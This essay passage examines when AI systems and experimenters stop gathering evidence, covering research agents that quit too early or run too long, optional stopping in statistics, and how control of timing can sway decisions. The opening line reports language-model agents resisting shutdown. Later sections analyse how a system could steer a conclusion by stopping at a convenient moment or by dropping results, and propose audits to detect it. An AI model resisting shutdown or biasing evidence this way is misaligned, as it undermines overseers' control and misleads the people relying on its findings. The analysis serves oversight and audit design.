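Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who found that some language models resisted shutdown when their tasks were unfinished. However, those models were agents, not predictors.

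### What training does to stopping

The incentives described so far come from the score, but a trained system can also stop at the wrong point because of how its training went, even when the score is sound. Cheng and Huan describe this problem in their simulated search for a pollution source, where a moving sensor can take up to four measurements.

Early in training, the network moves the sensor badly, so later measurements provide little information. The estimated continuation value is therefore too low, and the stopping rule ends campaigns early. The network learns only from the measurements it takes, so it gets little experience of the later positions where better movements would have provided more information. The low estimate and the early stopping persist, much as the mistake about the neglected stain did.

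Their remedy, which they call a curriculum, is to override the stopping rule during training. At first, the simulated campaign nearly always continues even when the rule would end it. The probability of following the rule rises gradually and exceeds 0.999 for the last 30 rounds of training. After training, the program always follows the rule.

With a penalty of 0.5 nats per measurement, the policy from ordinary training stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average. The policy trained with the curriculum took slightly more than three and scored substantially higher. In one simulated search, the ordinary policy stopped after two measurements with 0.436 nats of information, for a total of −0.564 after the penalties. The curriculum policy moved the sensor differently, took three measurements and gained 3.698 nats, for a total of 2.198. The averages are better evidence than this single search,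 which was chosen as an illustration.

Both policies were trained on the same reward, so the early stopping was a failure to learn what would earn more reward. At a penalty of 0.8, the two kinds of training again led to different stopping points, but the final rewards were similar. The difference came from the order of the training examples, though someone who watched only the shorter campaigns might conclude that the system preferred to stop early. Even with the remedy, training on the pollution problem became unstable or settled on worse policies when Cheng and Huan began to enforce the stopping rule too quickly.

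### Research agents that stop too soon or too late

Language models that carry out research as agents often stop too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max, a language model from Alibaba, wrote down a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then declared it was stopping. The run lasted four turns, or about 65 seconds, and the agent received a reward of zero, having run no experiment. This single example doesn't show how common such failures are.

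*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar problem in its trial runs, where agents explored too little before committing to an approach. The researchers then asked the agents to spend a minimum amount of time on early exploration. In the main study, the agents used hundreds of hours of computing time on real experiments but still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. A long campaign can therefore still involve premature decisions, because an agent may stop exploring alternatives long before it stops working.

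An outside program can block a premature stop. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) found that agents tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. The study added a loop that checked the work and could send the agent back. In one run, the loop made the agent try new combinations and then accepted a cautious result that kept the original baseline. In another, it rejected a candidate whose advantage was within the range of random variation. The extra work in the first run didn't produce a discovery, which is reassuring because a loop that required a positive result before letting the agent stop would favour false positives.

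Training by reward doesn't reliably prevent early stopping. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5 percent of the recorded runs. It also cites CaRT, a study showing that models may rely on superficial stopping rules, such as the number of turns taken, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact. An agent using such a rule would seem to stop sensibly in campaigns of the usual length but fail in unusually short or long ones.

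Other agents continue too long. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that faced persistent obstacles, comparing 4,344 pairs of runs, 543 per model. In 4,271 pairs, sufficient evidence appeared in both runs. Some models usually declared the task complete, while others often continued until they reached the 80-step limit. When the obstacle was only temporary, some agents handed the task back too soon. Because an average would hide these differences, the paper also reports results for each model.

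*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgement of the evidence. The agents searched sources that sometimes returned nothing useful, and they rarely stopped when they judged the results useless. The paper tested several explanations, including that agents thought they weren't allowed to answer without evidence. When given permission to stop, the small model Qwen3-8B did stop earlier, but regardless of the evidence. In a test where the source failed three times and then recovered, on 55 percent of the questions it answered before seeing any real result.

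Telling the agents the stopping rule helped only partly, and no model succeeded as often as it did when an outside program enforced the rule. In a further test of whether the agents were losing count of the useless results, Qwen2.5-7B beat the enforced rule, but only by stopping early regardless of the evidence. These were mostly small models, and larger ones may do better. For a laboratory with models like these, the practical course is to let the model judge each result and have the scaffold count the results and decide when to stop.

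## Stopping at a convenient moment: can it bias the conclusion?

In the coin game, a forecaster could raise its score by stopping while it was ahead, but this gave nobody a false belief about the coin. A system that decides when to end a scientific campaign might be able to create one about what is being studied. Suppose it ends the seedling tests as soon as blue results take the lead, and the grower concludes that a fungus killed the tray. The timing may have biased that conclusion, depending on how the grower interprets the results and what they know about the stopping rule.

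### Repeated significance tests

Many scientists interpret results with significance tests, which start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly report an effect when the p-value is below 0.05, so if they test once, they will wrongly report an effect in 5 percent of the cases where there is none.

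Testing again whenever new data arrive raises this rate, because each test is another chance for a false positive. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase for equally spaced tests on measurements with bell-curve errors. The chance of at least one false positive is about 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five, 19 percent with ten and 32 percent with fifty, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of tests grows without limit. A system with the goal of reporting an effect could therefore achieve it just by experimenting until a test came out significant.

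According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each of ten tests brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 percent. He also urged researchers to specify the number and timing of the tests in the trial's protocol. The threshold depends on the number of tests, so the correction works only if someone announces that number beforehand and the system keeps to it.

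But a campaign may have no limit on its length. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that researchers can't keep the significance threshold constant in an unlimited test, though they can come arbitrarily close. It also mentions always-valid bounds, which control the rate of false positives no matter when the test stops.

### One set of data, two stopping rules

Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives at least 9 heads in 12 tosses:

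(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073.

If the plan was to toss until the third tail, the p-value is the chance of at least 9 heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.033.

*The likelihood principle*, a section of an online textbook, works through the same example. The tosses are identical under both plans, but the result is statistically significant only under the second.

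The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two theories. For a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time against a fair one, it is

(0.75⁹ × 0.25³) / 0.5¹² = 4.8

under either plan. The plans differ in how many orders of heads and tails could have produced the result (220 if the number of tosses was fixed, 55 if the last toss had to be a tail), but that number multiplies both probabilities and cancels.

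In *The Likelihood Principle* (1988), Berger and Wolpert defend the view that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihoods. It follows that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to what the data show. Allan Birnbaum derived the principle in 1962 from two ideas that statisticians trust more. One is that an adequate summary of the data preserves all the evidence. The other is that experiments nobody performed should not affect the conclusion. For example, if a coin toss sends a sample to a laboratory in New York instead of one in California, the analysis should not depend on what the California laboratory might have found.

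Berger and Wolpert admit that they are not impartial about the likelihood principle, and that most statisticians have ignored it, partly because its consequences seem absurd. *U-Phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012) gives an example. One researcher plans 169 measurements and finds an average 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5 percent level. Another keeps measuring until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which first happens at the 169th measurement. By the likelihood principle, the two results are equally good evidence, although the second researcher was certain to get such a result eventually.

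But the evidence in both cases is weak. Suppose the rival to "the true mean is zero" is that the mean comes from a bell curve with variance 1, the same as the measurement error. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, give the odds in favour of this rival, starting from even odds, as

exp( n²x̄² / (2(n + 1)) ) / √(n + 1),

where x̄ is the average of n measurements. With 169 measurements and an average of 1.96/13, the odds are 0.52, so the data favour the null hypothesis by almost 2 to 1. Someone who used these odds would not have reported an effect under either plan.

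### Why a Bayesian is protected on average

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. It can't shift a Bayesian's probabilities in a chosen direction on average. The first stain test, for example, is equally likely to move the grower's probability of a fungus from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, so the average stays at 0.5. If the grower expected the test to raise that probability, they should have raised it already.

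The same is true at every later step, so it holds for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and the general result is the optional stopping theorem. The theorem's conditions exclude cases such as a gambler with unlimited credit who plays until he is ahead, but probabilities meet them because they always lie between 0 and 1.

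Suppose a system's goal is to make the grower blame a fungus. It can use at most three stains, and it stops as soon as blue results outnumber colourless ones. The table compares this rule with always using three stains.

| Final probability of a fungus | Chance with a budget of three | Chance when stopping at a blue lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
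| 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Under the biased rule, the system concludes that a fungus is the more likely cause in 58 percent of campaigns instead of 50 percent, but it gives up the chance of three blue results in a row, which would have been much stronger evidence of a fungus. The average final probability is 0.5 in both columns. The probabilities are also still accurate, since a fungus is the cause in 80 percent of the campaigns that end at 0.8.

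The theorem also limits how often a system can reach strong evidence for a conclusion. Suppose it continues until the probability of a fungus reaches at least 0.95, however long that takes. Let q be the chance that it ever succeeds. The average final probability is at least 0.95q, since failed campaigns can't end below zero, and it can't exceed 0.5. Therefore

q ≤ 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.526.

If the cause is a lack of minerals, the limit is much lower. Among campaigns that reach 0.95, a fungus is the true cause at least 19 times as often as minerals are. Since a fungus is the cause in half of all campaigns, those that reach 0.95 when minerals are the cause make up at most 0.5/19 of the total. Minerals are the cause in the other half, so the system can reach 0.95 in at most 1/19 of those campaigns, or about 5.3 percent. With the strong stain, the actual figure is 1/64, because the odds jump from 16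 to 1 to 64 to 1.

This limit doesn't rise with the number of looks at the data, unlike the false positive rate of a significance test. De Heide and Grünwald describe a simulation in which Jeffrey Rouder checked the odds in 40,000 experiments, half of them with no real effect. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The stated odds matched how often each hypothesis had produced the data, just as they had with a fixed number of observations.

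### Stopping at someone else's threshold

The optional stopping theorem implies that choosing when to stop can't shift beliefs on average, but it can still shift decisions. Suppose a committee hires a candidate whenever the probability that the candidate is good is at least 2/3. A chair who wants the candidate hired whether or not the candidate is good can call the vote as soon as the probability reaches 2/3, because waiting for 0.99 would gain the chair nothing.

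Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, analyse this strategy, and returned to it in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). In their model, a leader can obtain any number of results for free, and the decision-maker sees each one immediately. The leader has no private information and can only decide when to stop. If the starting probability is 1/2 and each result moves it only slightly, the chance of reaching 2/3 is

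0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75.

If the candidate is actually bad, it is still

(0.5 / 0.5) × (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5.

The committee therefore hires half of the bad candidates. It would have hired only good ones if the discussion had continued until the truth was practically certain. Both figures equal the martingale limits, which the chair can reach because the steps are small and nothing forces an early vote when the evidence looks bad.

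Having the option to compromise can make matters worse for the committee. Suppose the committee can also make a temporary offer, which is its best choice when the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. A temporary offer is worth 1 to the committee, and a correct permanent decision is worth 1.5. If the chair values a temporary offer more than half as much as a permanent one, the chair's best plan is to stop at 1/3 as well as at 2/3. The committee's expected payoff is then 1, the same as if it had made a temporary offer with no discussion, so the evidence did not help the committee even though all of it was genuine.

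This influence depends on the decision-maker having a threshold. If the chance of hiring rose in proportion to the probability that the candidate was good, the chair would gain nothing by stopping early, because the average probability never changes.

The effect also shrinks if the decision-maker can easily obtain more evidence. Suppose the committee can learn the truth at a cost equal to a tenth of the value of a correct permanent decision. If the chair stopped at 2/3, the committee would pay to learn the truth. The chair therefore has to continue until the probability is 0.9, when checking is no longer worth the cost to the committee, and then only one bad candidate in nine gets hired. A USC press release about the published paper says that competing sources of information also weaken the effect and can sometimes remove it. A laboratory could get a similar benefit by letting its director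 order another experiment after the system has stopped.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds research costs. An informer with a stake in the decision, such as a drug company, pays for the research and wants approval whether or not the drug works, while an evaluator, such as a regulator, wants to approve only good drugs. If the informer controls the research and can make one final request for approval, it stops as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the evaluator to approve. As research costs and the penalty for delay approach zero, controlling when to stop gives the informer as much influence as complete freedom to design the experiment would.

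When research and delay cost nothing, the evaluator can prevent all errors by committing to a standard of evidence beforehand, because the informer then has to keep experimenting until the truth is clear. When they do have costs, a very strict standard makes the informer abandon good drugs too early, so an evaluator who can commit should choose a more lenient standard than one who can keep asking for more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani find that this commitment makes both sides better off than they would be without it. They also find that leaving control with the informer can be best for society when research is expensive enough. An announced standard is therefore a good safeguard against a biased system, but it has to allow for the cost of the experiments.

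### When the stop itself is evidence

In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the committee learns nothing new from the chair's decision to stop, because everyone has the same evidence. The committee would learn something if the decision depended on information that the others lacked.

*Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (Lindsey, 1997) gives an example that carries over to the seedlings. A laboratory runs four stain tests. If the fourth is blue, it reports all four, and if the fourth is colourless, it reports only the first three. Suppose the grower receives one blue result and two colourless ones. If the grower takes them at face value, the probability of a fungus is 0.2. But the missing result must have been colourless, so the correct probability is 0.059. A grower who knew the rule could infer the missing result from the number of results reported.

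A grower who didn't know the rule would be misled even on average. Their probability would start at 0.5 and average 0.55 after they saw the reported results. The optional stopping theorem doesn't apply, because the decision to end the record after three tests depends on the fourth. Lindsey contrasts this with a rule that stops if the third result is a failure and otherwise runs one more test. That rule is acceptable because it uses only reported results.

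Something similar could happen without anyone hiding a result. Suppose a predictor has learned from other greenhouses that a fungus is almost certainly to blame, and the grower has not seen those data. With a penalty of 0.05 nats, the one-step rule would then end the campaign before any test. A grower who knew the rule could infer that the predictor's odds were at least about 14 to 1 for one of the causes, but not which one. Without the predictor's probability or the data behind it, the grower might take the lack of tests to mean that the question was unimportant.

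The remedy is to base stopping decisions only on data that the decision-maker also has, and to report every result, including any obtained after the experiment appeared to end. Lindsey adds a reason to record the order of the results. Suppose a record of coin tosses shows one head followed by four tails, repeated many times. Judging by the totals, the coin seems to land heads a fifth of the time, but the regular pattern suggests that the tosses aren't independent, in which case the calculation based on the totals is wrong.

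### When the starting assumptions are wrong

The protection for Bayesians assumes that one of their theories is true and that their starting probabilities are reasonable. Suppose a virus killed the seedlings, but the predictor considers only a fungus and a lack of minerals. Suppose also that the stain turns blue half the time when a virus is present. Each result then multiplies or divides the odds by four with equal probability, so the odds wander up and down without settling. A system that kept testing until the odds favored a fungus by 64 to 1 would eventually succeed. It would have a 76 percent chance of doing so within 100 stains, compared with less than 2 percent if a lack of minerals were the cause.

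A full record would help here, because a stain that turns blue half the time fits neither theory, and a check like Shah and Kartik's misfit score could detect the mismatch.

Starting probabilities cause a subtler problem. De Heide and Grünwald point out that many Bayesian researchers choose them for convenience, not because they represent anyone's beliefs. The stated odds may still be accurate when averaged over those starting probabilities, but optional stopping can make them inaccurate for a particular effect size.

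The extreme case is a starting distribution that spreads equal weight over the whole number line. Its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a real probability distribution and the theorem doesn't apply. A researcher who starts this way and measures until the average is 1.96 standard errors above zero will give the true mean a 97.5 percent probability of being positive. The researcher is certain to reach that point eventually, even if the true mean is exactly zero. A laboratory that lets a system choose when to stop should therefore check how its conclusions change under other reasonable starting probabilities.

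### What steering requires

To steer a campaign towards a chosen conclusion, a system has to treat the possible conclusions differently, and the power to stop doesn't by itself make it do so. The one-step rule treats a fungus and a lack of minerals alike, so it would stop at the same point if an auditor swapped the blue and colourless results throughout a recorded campaign. The rule that stops at a blue lead would instead end one version after the first stain and continue the other.

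This check works because the two theories about the seedlings are symmetrical. In other campaigns, an auditor could change only the decision-maker's threshold. A system whose goal was to get a candidate hired would stop at 2/3 for one committee and at 0.9 for a stricter one, while a rule that gave information a fixed value would stop at the same point for both. A change in the stopping point would not prove bias, though, because a system whose goal was to help the committee choose well would also take the threshold into account.

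A preference among conclusions could come from training. If a company rewarded a system whenever a regulator approved a drug, the system would have the same reason as the committee's chair to stop early. Scores that reward long or short campaigns don't favour either conclusion directly, but they can still affect decisions. Suppose a regulator approves a drug only when the probability that it works reaches 0.95, and each drug starts at 0.5. A system that ended every campaign after one or two weak tests would leave nearly all the drugs unapproved, including the ones that worked. This could happen even if the system had no preference against approval and all its probabilities were correct. An audited scaffold would help people find the cause, because they could compare its written penalty for each experiment with the harm to patients from a missed treatment.
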